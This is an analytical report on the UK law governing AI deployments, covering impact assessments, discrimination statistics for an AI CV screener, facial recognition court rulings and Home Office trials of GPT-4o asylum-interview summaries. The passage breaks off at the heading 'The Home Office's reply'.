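The ICO's findings on 37 employers give some indirect evidence about how accurate DPIAs are. Sixteen of the employers were probably letting their recruitment tools make decisions. If they believed that people were making those decisions, and said so in a DPIA, they got one of its most important fields wrong.

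One well-known DPIA concerned My AI, a chatbot that Snap built on OpenAI's technology and offered to all Snapchat users in April 2023. That October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, particularly to children. Snap then made a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024, when the chatbot had been in general use for over a year.

Deployers sometimes fail to write a required assessment. In 2020 the government launched NHS Test and Trace, England's system for tracing the contacts of people with Covid-19, without a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It admitted this after the campaign organisation Open Rights Group threatened legal action. The launch was an emergency measure, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary projects. But the programme collected sensitive data from huge numbers of people, which is when a DPIA is most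 useful.

The number of AI assessments that public bodies should have made is unclear. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the Open Rights Group, counts over 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Some contracts may cover several uses of AI, and others may cover none that affects individuals, so the number of assessments due could be well above or below 1,500.

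### Paperwork or a useful check

Critics worry that assessments become paperwork. An organisation writes its own, sometimes after choosing a product, and can simply repeat the supplier's claims. The ICO advises against copying large sections of a supplier's literature, which suggests that some organisations do. Even a thorough equality assessment need not change the outcome. The council could record that the assistant will put disabled applicants at a disadvantage, give little weight to that finding and go ahead, provided the result isn't unlawful discrimination.

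Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that public sector AI currently gets no meaningful scrutiny. The paper proposes pre-deployment assessments of data protection, the equality duty and the human rights at stake in each use, followed by regular audits. In a foreword, the Labour MP Allison Gardner calls for equality assessments to be mandatory for government AI. The UN human rights office wants independent assessments, and checks throughout a system's life, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

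A legal requirement would probably produce more equality assessments in England, but not necessarily better ones. Data protection impact assessments were already compulsory when the government launched Test and Trace without one. Independent assessors would more directly address the problem of organisations assessing themselves, but they would cost more and know less about how the council's managers behave when they are busy.

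The best argument for assessments is that they raise questions while the answers can still change the plan. Before signing a contract, the council can insist on separate error rates for different kinds of CV, permission to run its own tests and notice of any change of model. After signing, it could only ask the supplier for them. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* lists questions on equality and data protection for each person involved in a council's purchase. Asking about alternatives could save the council the whole cost of the assistant if three screening questions would be enough.

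Assessments also leave a record. Burges Salmon's *Artificial intelligence in public services*, a law firm's summary of EHRC guidance, advises public bodies to keep evidence such as meeting minutes and to publish their results. Leslie told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people need to see the choices behind a system as well as the technology. A judge would struggle to work out why a language model gave an applicant a low score, but could easily read the council's reasons for thinking two minutes per application was enough. The record can also help the council defend itself. According to the *Public Sector Equality Duty* guidance, a body that has not complied with the duty may find it harder to justify a measure that could be discriminatory.

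The record is useful only if someone can judge it. At the same hearing Ravi Naik, a data rights lawyer, asked whether a regulator would have the skills and resources to examine a technical system properly, or would defer to it. A judge or councillor could have the same difficulty with the eight fields that need the council's own tests.

The defence is stronger for the 18 fields that no test can fill, because working out the purpose, the alternatives and the route for complaints is useful in itself. The critics have a better case on the other eight, because the council could write "low risk" in all of them without running the assistant on a single application, and the form would look complete. A councillor could check quickly by asking where the numbers in those eight fields came from.

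## What makes a use of AI lawful

A councillor who traced the numbers in the council's forms back to a proper test would learn how the assistant behaves. That still wouldn't show that the council may use it. The argument that a test of the model can't answer that question has three premises:

1. Law judges what someone does with an AI system, in a context.
2. The legal tests turn on the purpose of the use, whether it is necessary, the people it affects, the alternatives and the safeguards.
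3. A model-level result, meaning a test result about a model on its own, fixes none of these.

If all three are true, no result about a model can settle whether a use of it is lawful. One way to check this is to look for two uses of the same model, one lawful and one unlawful. Every result about the model is the same for both, so something else must explain the difference. The conclusion would be wrong if some fact about a model made every use of it lawful or every use unlawful.

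The first premise describes most British regulation of AI fairly well. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 regulators whose work covers AI, none of them dedicated to it. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers over AI apply "at the deployment and use-case level" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Witnesses from the ICO and the EHRC confirmed at the same hearing that their organisations cannot approve or veto an AI product in advance.

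Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which do need approval before sale. A medicine's licence covers particular conditions and doses, so a regulator that approved AI products would probably have to approve them for stated uses too.

### Data protection law

An organisation needs one of the lawful bases listed in Article 6 of the UK GDPR to use personal data. A supermarket that screens job applicants would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". It would have to name the interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh it against the applicants' interests. A council can't use this basis for its official tasks. It would more likely argue that it needs the data for a public task, or to take steps towards a contract at the applicant's request.

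Both of the council's options require its use of the assistant to be necessary, not just convenient. If three screening questions would find equally good candidates with less personal data, the council would struggle to show that it needs the assistant.

Whether a use is lawful also depends on its purpose. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought new rules on the lawfulness of processing into force on 5 February 2026. They include a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, for which an organisation can skip the weighing exercise. A charity might therefore skip it when using a model to look for signs of neglect in its case notes, but would have to do it when using the same model to screen job applicants on the basis of its legitimate interests.

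Processing must also be fair. The ICO says this means using data in ways that people would reasonably expect, and without unjustified harm to them. Applicants who send a council their CV to be considered for a job don't expect the supplier to keep it and use it to build products for other employers.

The 2025 Act also changed the rules on decisions that software takes without meaningful human involvement. Before, an organisation could leave a significant decision to software only if a contract made this necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. Now it can do so on almost any lawful basis, provided that it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions, close to the old ones, still apply if the decision relies even partly on especially sensitive data, such as data on health, religion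 or ethnicity.

Lawyers disagree about how much protection people have lost. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the barrister Louise Hooper reports that campaigners think the Act weakened the old rules. Janis Wong of the Law Society points out that organisations no longer need a person's consent. Consent was only one of three ways to comply with the old rules, so losing it matters less than it might seem. The larger change is that the Act permits, with conditions, what the old rules banned with exceptions.

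At the same hearing, Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, described a gap in the new safeguards. People have a right to information when software alone made a decision about them, but no matching right when a human took part. Organisations must still explain in general terms how they use personal data, but a rejected applicant may not learn from this that an AI system scored the application.

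The rules could therefore differ from one applicant to the next, even though the council uses the same model for all of them. If the manager only glances at a low score, the safeguards apply, as in the ICO's example of the red applications. If that score partly reflects a mention of chemotherapy on the CV, the stricter conditions apply too.

### The shortlist

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits two main kinds of discrimination in hiring. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, and an employer can justify it only when the characteristic is age. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule or practice to everyone when it puts a group and the person complaining at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

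Suppose the council runs a larger recruitment round and receives 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. The assistant shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70.

Under a guideline adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The council's ratio was 0.70, and it would have needed to shortlist 48 women to reach 0.80. The guideline is a rule of thumb with exceptions, such as when the numbers are very small. An American employer can also defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give adverse impact cases low priority, but that order didn't stop individuals from suing.

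British law has no fixed threshold. A tribunal would look at the size of the gap, the number of people and whether chance could explain it. If the assistant's scores were unrelated to sex, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time, so the women would have a reasonable but not overwhelming case.

An older case shows that British courts may require justification for a much smaller gap. In *Seymour-Smith*, women challenged a rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. That ratio of 0.89 would pass the American guideline, but in 2000 a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap had lasted long enough to need justification. They accepted the government's justification, so the rule survived.

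The women wouldn't have to explain how the assistant produced the gap. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a test civil servants had to pass for promotion, the Supreme Court decided that claimants need not prove why a practice disadvantages their group. That helps claimants against employers who use AI when nobody knows exactly why a model gave a particular score.

Once the women had shown the disadvantage, the council would have to justify its practice. Choosing people who can do the job well is a legitimate aim. The council would need evidence that the scores help it choose them, and that it had no reasonable alternative that would disadvantage women less. The time the assistant saves might help justify the practice, but an employer can't justify discrimination on cost alone.

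### One model, several answers

Suppose the gap comes from career breaks. The assistant shortlists 35% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 10% of those with a gap, whatever their sex. Of the 200 men, 160 have an unbroken history and 40 have a gap. Of the 200 women, 88 have an unbroken history and 112 have a gap. The shortlist then works out as follows:

men: 35% × 160 + 10% × 40 = 56 + 4 = 60

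women: 35% × 88 + 10% × 112 ≈ 31 + 11 = 42

A test that changed only the name on each CV would find no bias, because a man and a woman with the same history have the same chance. The supplier could truthfully advertise that result, and the women with career gaps could still win their case.

Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers can build a system to be fair to individuals or to groups, but very rarely to both. In this example, the assistant treats individuals with the same history alike, but the groups fare differently. The council could even out the groups' results by adding points to every woman's score, but that would normally be direct discrimination against men. Stopping the assistant from counting career gaps for anyone would be safer.

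Hooper also said that data protection law doesn't cover "proxy" data, meaning facts that stand in for a characteristic such as sex. Taken literally, that is too broad, since a career gap on a named person's CV is personal data, though it doesn't get the extra protection that data about health or ethnicity does. Discrimination law is more useful here because it covers the effect on women, whatever kind of data caused it.

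Even if everything else stays the same, whether the scores are justified can depend on the job. If the council is hiring customer-service staff and gives them all four weeks' training, it would find it hard to explain why a two-year break should count against anyone. Recent experience matters much more if the council urgently needs shift leaders for a flood control room, who must work unsupervised from their first day. In that case, a tribunal might well accept the same scores, and the same ratio of 0.70, as justified.

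A different set of applicants could remove the problem, so that no justification would be needed. If 148 of the 200 women had an unbroken history, the assistant would shortlist about 57 of them. The ratio would be 0.95, and few lawyers would bring the case.

The council could also move the cut-off. The table assumes that the scores of applicants with a career gap and of those without one follow bell curves of equal width.

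| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Ratio | How often chance alone would give a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 (10%) | 13 (6.5%) | 0.65 | 20% |
| Original | 60 (30%) | 42 (21%) | 0.70 | 4% |
| Low | 158 (79%) | 137 (68.5%) | 0.87 | 2% |

The high cut-off has the worst ratio, but it gives the women the weakest statistical evidence because so few people get through. The low cut-off passes the American guideline but gives the strongest evidence. It rejects 63 women and 42 men, so women are one and a half times as likely as men to be rejected. A lawyer who knew only how the model scores CVs couldn't tell which cut-off the council had used.

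A better test would include the job, the cut-off and the council's own applicants, but it would then be a test of the council's use and not a model-level result. Such a test could measure the disadvantage to women. At the original cut-off, 18 more women would have reached the shortlist if women had succeeded at the men's rate. Someone would still have to judge whether the benefit of using the scores outweighs that disadvantage.

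### The Human Rights Act

Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Human Rights Act binds only public bodies, whereas the Equality Act covers employers and service providers generally. A council and a supermarket could therefore use the same AI assistant in the same way and face different legal tests.

The right most often relevant to AI is the right to respect for private life. A public body that interferes with it needs a legal basis, and the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials may act. The interference must also be proportionate. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court set out four questions that judges now use:

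- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
- Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure have achieved it without an unacceptable loss?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person and the community?

The council's assistant would probably pass. Councils have a legal power to appoint staff, and scoring CVs that people chose to send is at most a mild intrusion. But if the council used the same model to search applicants' social media accounts for signs of depression, it would have trouble finding a clear legal basis, and a judge would want to know why it hadn't simply asked about each applicant's ability to do the job.

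Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that public bodies must also base a decision about a person on that person's own circumstances, and that AI tends to generalise about groups. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked how this differed from the way economists have always used statistics. Lefley replied that the machines are much faster and have a "veneer of neutrality". Swayne has a point, since officials used crude generalisations long before AI, but the law has always required them to consider the individual as well. Officials may be more tempted to skip that step when a computer gives the answer.

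Stephenson's example was HMRC, the tax authority, which used AI to look for parents who had left the country and were still claiming child benefit. In 63% of the cases, the parents had not left permanently. Some might have returned over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. A model could have processed the travel records perfectly and still produced those errors, because the records were poor evidence of where people lived. Officials would have caught many of the errors by asking each family before stopping the payments.

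### When the model itself is the problem

The law also restricts some things regardless of what their owners do with them. Lefley gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an analogy with knives. Some types are illegal to make, others are illegal to sell to certain people, and it is an offence to carry a knife without good reason. Only the first rule threatens the third premise, because it depends only on the type of knife. AI law has at least three possible equivalents.

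The first concerns training data. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regulator's remit runs from training a model to the apps on someone's phone. A developer might therefore break the law before anyone uses the model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considered how such a breach affects later users in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

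The board's answer depends first on whether the model still contains personal data. The board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later operation, but a deployer that puts new personal data into it must still follow the law for that data.

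If the model isn't anonymous, a deployer should make a reasonable check on how the developer trained it, such as whether the data came from a breach or whether a court or regulator has already found the training unlawful. Regulators can order a developer to delete the data and, in serious cases, the model, in which case a deployer would lose the product even if it had done nothing wrong.

Here a test result about a model matters in law, because testers can try to extract personal data from the model. But finding none in 3,000 attempts is weak evidence that a cleverer attack would fail. Nor is the result enough to make a later use lawful, because a council could use a perfectly anonymous model to discriminate.

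No general rule against models with doubtful training data has emerged since the opinion. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused an urgent request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, provisionally accepting that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing that basis for AI development into the GDPR. US regulators had gone further in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos.

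The opinion doesn't bind the UK, where the law is less settled. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it is unclear how to apply a person's right to deletion when their data can't be deleted from a model. Filters that stop the model from repeating the data might be one answer. Lawfulness would then depend partly on the system around the model, and so on how the model is used.

### Models made for illegal images

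A stronger counterexample is a model adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. The images were already illegal, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the law to the models. It creates an offence in England and Wales of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing, including a computer program, "made or adapted for use" in creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Someone who knowingly keeps such a model would commit the offence even if they never generated an image. Ministers had not brought the offence into force by late August 2026.

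The offence depends on what the model is for. Many image models could produce illegal material if a user got round their safeguards, but that alone doesn't mean someone made or adapted them to do so. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet says that the offence is aimed at offenders who train ordinary models further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and that it will not criminalise AI developers. A capability test might support a prosecution, but prosecutors would also want to know what the defendant did to the model and why.

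A related offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of real people. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence depends on whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. The defendant has a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person shown. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the offence.

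Safeguard tests are directly relevant to that defence. A supplier would have useful evidence if its filters had stopped almost every attempt by skilled testers, but little to offer if it had never tested them. Even so, the court would consider all the steps the supplier took together, including how it advertised the tool and how it responded to complaints.

Testing whether a model can generate illegal images is legally risky, because a test that gets past the safeguards produces one. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies either could not run such tests or took a serious legal risk by doing so, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed. The Act therefore lets ministers make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the government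 wants technology firms and child safety charities to be able to check models before release.

An earlier version of the Bill let ministers authorise tests only to investigate generators of child sexual abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed replacing this with a wider power, under which testers could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether anyone could use it to do so. The first question is close to the new offence. The second is an ordinary safeguard test, and covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as child abuse images. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend it, charge fees, and make it an offence for testers to break the conditions. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that the final Act kept the power, but ministers must make the regulations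 and authorise testers before those testers are protected.

The testing rules also show how much the use matters, even for these models. Possessing one will be a crime, but an authorised tester, a police investigator or an Ofcom official can possess the same file lawfully. These exceptions all exist to prevent or investigate the harm. An employer, council or hospital could not lawfully use such a model for any ordinary purpose, because of what the model is.

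### Duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers based on the kind of model they make. Developers of general-purpose models must, with some exceptions for open models, keep technical documents and give information to suppliers who build on their models. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models have further duties, including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, regardless of how customers use it.

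These duties are exceptions to the first premise, because they apply before any deployer has done anything. But they bind the developer, and neither a breach nor compliance by itself determines whether a customer's use is lawful. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and it bans some other uses. For example, it bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, though the same software might be lawful in market research.

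The UK has no equivalent duties. A witness told Parliament that ministers had described a promised AI bill as being for "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about systems already in use. In its September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and said that powerful developers can pass their liability to the organisations that deploy AI. The committee wants a new regulator and an AI Act. Its 20 recommendations would impose due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers, and would ban emotion inference (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

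The committee is right that the council can do little about a fault in a model it has never seen. Hooper made the same complaint at the December 2025 hearing, calling it inappropriate for deployers to carry risks that nobody has properly explained to them. New duties on developers would make some of those faults less common and could help the council recover its losses, but they wouldn't help a tribunal decide whether a flood control room needs people with unbroken work histories.

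### How much of the argument survives

The argument holds in a narrower form. A fact about a model can occasionally show that an employer's use of it is unlawful, as with a model adapted to generate abuse images, but no fact about a general-purpose model can show that every use of it is lawful, because a deployer could tell even a good model to reject every woman who applies.

The third premise is also too strong. Test results can help answer several of the legal questions, though not all of them. If a model ranked CVs no better than chance for any kind of job, no employer could call it a sensible way to choose staff. One bad result could therefore rule out a whole class of uses, unless a supplier had fixed the weakness. A good result would show only that the model might be suitable, and the employer would still have to show that its own use was necessary and fair.

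A good model-level result comes closest to helping the council on direct discrimination. The council can't justify marking a woman down because of her sex, so purpose and necessity don't matter, only whether the assistant did it. Tests that change only the name on a CV can check this well. A clean result for the model would be some evidence in the council's favour, though a test of the assistant itself would be better. But to answer the women with career gaps, the council would have to explain why this job needs someone who has never taken a break.

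## Two tested deployments: police facial recognition and asylum summaries

Two British public services have already run the kind of test the council would need for its own assistant. Police forces commissioned tests of their facial recognition software, and courts have twice ruled on how the police use it. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, evaluated two AI tools that help its staff decide asylum claims, and three barristers then examined whether using them is lawful.

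### Thresholds and false matches

Live facial recognition compares people who walk past a police camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. The software turns each face into a set of measurements and scores its similarity to each face on the watchlist. If a score reaches a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The police can usually change the threshold. Lowering it finds more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false matches.

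A longer watchlist also produces more false matches, because each passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it. If the software wrongly matches any two faces with probability *p*, and the list has *N* people, the chance that an innocent passer-by triggers an alert is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ *Np*.

In a 2023 test for the police, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) put that chance at 1 in 60,000 for a list of 1,000 people and 1 in 6,000 for a list of 10,000. Both figures fit a *p* of about 1 in 60 million. The NPL figures come from the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

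The chance that an alert is wrong is a different number, because it also depends on how many wanted people the software recognises. Suppose 60,000 people who are not on a watchlist of 10,000 walk past the camera, and about ten of them trigger false alerts. If the software also recognises 40 wanted people, a fifth of the alerts are wrong. If it recognises only ten, half are wrong, even with the same software and threshold.

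### The test South Wales Police did not run

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its trial of live facial recognition. The force had used the cameras about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The High Court dismissed his claim, but he won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

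The force's rules did not make clear whom it could put on a watchlist or where it could use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". This also made the force's data protection impact assessment inadequate. Better software would not have fixed either problem. The court rejected Bridges's argument that the force's use of the cameras was a disproportionate interference with human rights, according to PILA's *England and Wales Court of Appeal finds use of facial recognition technology* (2020), a summary by an Irish public interest law group.

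The third successful ground was the public sector equality duty, and a test could have changed the outcome on it. The High Court had counted it in the force's favour that nobody had shown the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies look for such problems.

The force pointed out that officers checked every match before acting on it. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that the force could not learn from these checks whether its software was biased. The manufacturer gave evidence that it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on many ethnic groups, but it kept the details secret for commercial reasons. The judges found the secrecy understandable, but decided that the force could not meet its own duty by relying on the manufacturer's evidence.

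A police officer had also reviewed 290 alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of these, 208 were false, 124 for men and 84 for women. The officer could not turn those counts into error rates because the system had deleted the information on how many men and women had walked past, to protect their privacy. If half the passers-by were women, the false alert rate was about 1.5 times as high for men as for women. If only 30% were women, as might happen at a football match, the rate was about 1.6 times as high for women as for men.

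The court accepted that the force could not recover the missing data, but said that someone could still test the software for bias. It found that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves" on this, either directly or through independent checks. The force therefore broke the law by failing to investigate, even though the software may not have been biased. The court made a declaration to that effect, and both sides agreed that no other remedy was needed.

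The duty requires reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible", so the ruling does not oblige every public body to commission a laboratory study. But the city council would be in a weak position if its only evidence on bias were its supplier's assurances.

### Testing the cameras

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which now also runs the Centre for AI Measurement, did the kind of checking that South Wales Police had not done. The Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding for the work in August 2021. NPL's *Equitability study* (2023) covered both forces and three uses: live cameras, later searches of still images, and searches that an officer starts. The forces already knew from tests by NIST, the American measurement laboratory, that the algorithm performed well. They wanted to know how it performed in police operations, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific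 Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023).

To test the live cameras, NPL ran footage from real deployments through the software afterwards. At a threshold of 0.6, it found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study AI in policing, say that racial bias appeared at lower thresholds. They add that a difference can be unfair in practice without being statistically significant.

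False matches are so rare at a threshold of 0.6 that a test needs very many people to compare groups. If 10,000 people from each of two groups walked past and the rate was 1 in 6,000, each group would produce fewer than two false alerts on average. A difference of one false alert in one group and four in the other could easily be due to chance.

The Metropolitan Police later raised its threshold, and its records from the street look better than the test. Holgate and Farbey give these figures:

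| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60, rising to 0.64 in July | 1 for every 33,435 faces; 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

Between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025, the force scanned about 1.7 million people against lists averaging 15,537 names. The error rate NPL measured at a threshold of 0.6 would have produced about 440 false alerts, but the force recorded at most 12. The force's higher threshold probably explains much of the difference. Police records may also miss some errors, because officers can count an alert as false only if they realise it is wrong. Oswald and colleagues say the public still lacks systematic data on how often the cameras misidentify people from ethnic minorities.

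### The 2026 ruling

On 23 February 2024, when the threshold was still 0.6, the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The average error rate is a poor measure of his risk of a false match, because he looks like someone the police were seeking.

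Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. The force rewrote its policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement, but the case continued against the new policy. The claimants argued that the new policy still left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras.

The High Court disagreed on 21 April 2026. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security (including at major events), or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires a senior officer to consider proportionality each time. The judges contrasted this with the gaps identified in *Bridges*.

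NPL's results had little effect on the outcome. The judges set them out, but nobody challenged them, and neither side referred the judges to the text of the report. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached the equality duty. The judges refused to admit a professor's estimate that the policy would allow cameras in as much as 85% of London. The police had put the share of London in crime hotspots at 7.6%. The judges saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and whether it is lawful.

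*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. A later claimant could still argue that a particular deployment was disproportionate, or that the force's evidence on bias was inadequate. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reports that the ruling was set to go to appeal.

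### Searching 19 million photographs

NPL's next published test for the police covered different software, which compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Officers make around 25,000 such searches a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published that December, reports that when the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. It also reports that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

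When the person in the picture was not in the database, the software still returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT. NPL measured these rates at a lower setting, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

DESIblitz, a British Asian news site, reports that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that forces argued successfully against a measure to reduce it. According to Briefly's summary of the same title, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, then reversed the change a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share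 of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500 searches with a possible match. The police had an operational reason to object, but the figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is now in use, so outsiders cannot tell which of NPL's error rates apply.

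In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for their national association (the APCC), said it seemed clear that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm and planned to try it in operations in early 2026. It says the algorithm can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. Police reissued their guidance and updated their equality assessments, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes NPL's testing of another algorithm for a planned national matching service.

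The Home Office stresses that trained staff check every possible match. After Bridges, that alone would not satisfy the equality duty, although police now have test results that South Wales Police lacked. A claimant could also use those results against the police, and ask how far their leaders considered Black and Asian people when they restored a threshold they knew to be more biased. NPL's rates would help to show the disadvantage to these groups, and the police would have to explain why the extra leads justified it.

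### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office's asylum tools are closer to the council's assistant, because they use a general-purpose model. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. One tool summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other tool searches and summarises the Home Office's information about the countries people have fled.

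The Home Office tried out both tools with its own staff on real cases. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results:

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
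| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Evidence on accuracy | Specialists rejected 9% of summaries | 5% of surveyed users lacked confidence in it |

The 23-minute saving cut the time by 32%, so staff apparently spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share in both groups. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

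For the summaries, that conclusion depends on a check by technical specialists, who read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested only decisions made with checked summaries. Without that check, decision-makers would also receive the faulty summaries, and the pilot does not show how many of the faults they would notice.

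The Home Office also acknowledges that the pilot of the summaries was too small to compare outcomes for every group of applicants, that the offices were not a representative sample, and that staff reported their own data.

### What the barristers found missing

In March 2026 the campaign group Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned on the tools, *The use of artificial intelligence tools by government*. Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it, according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, an announcement by Cloisters, the chambers where Allen and Masters work. The opinion is an informed argument based on public information, not a ruling.

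They did not argue that AI has no place in asylum work. If decision-makers still consider the whole transcript and the original country information, the barristers see no problem with using summaries as an aid. But they found no public evidence of several things they thought necessary:

- a measurement of the search tool's accuracy, beyond asking users how confident they were;
- a definition of an inaccurate summary, and a standard for how many are acceptable;
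- references linking each summary to the transcript;
- enough testing for bias;
- a chance for applicants to see a summary and correct it;
- a comparison with simpler options, such as an index to the transcript or clearer country notes.

The barristers linked these gaps to specific legal duties. The *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case, requires a public body to take reasonable steps to inform itself before making a decision. They argued that the duty is especially demanding in asylum cases, because a mistake could send someone back to persecution, and that the Home Office risks breaching it without proper tests of accuracy and bias.

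An individual decision could also be unlawful, for example if a summary omits an account of torture and the decision-maker does not read the transcript, because the decision then ignores evidence that the law requires the Home Office to consider. The barristers also thought it likely to be unlawful, on grounds of fairness, that applicants were not told about the tools, even if the summaries contained no errors.

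Parts of the opinion are weaker. It assumes that the search tool, like the summary tool, gives no references, but users in the pilot reported that the search tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The opinion also treats the Home Office's quality check as a comparison of outcomes, but the Home Office describes it as a review of whether decisions were sound. Still, neither kind of check would reliably reveal that a summary had left out an important fact.

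The barristers also suspected that staff could save time only by relying on the summaries instead of the transcripts. The pilot can't show whether this is true, because staff who knew the outline of a story might read the transcript a third faster or skip a third of it.

### The Home Office's reply

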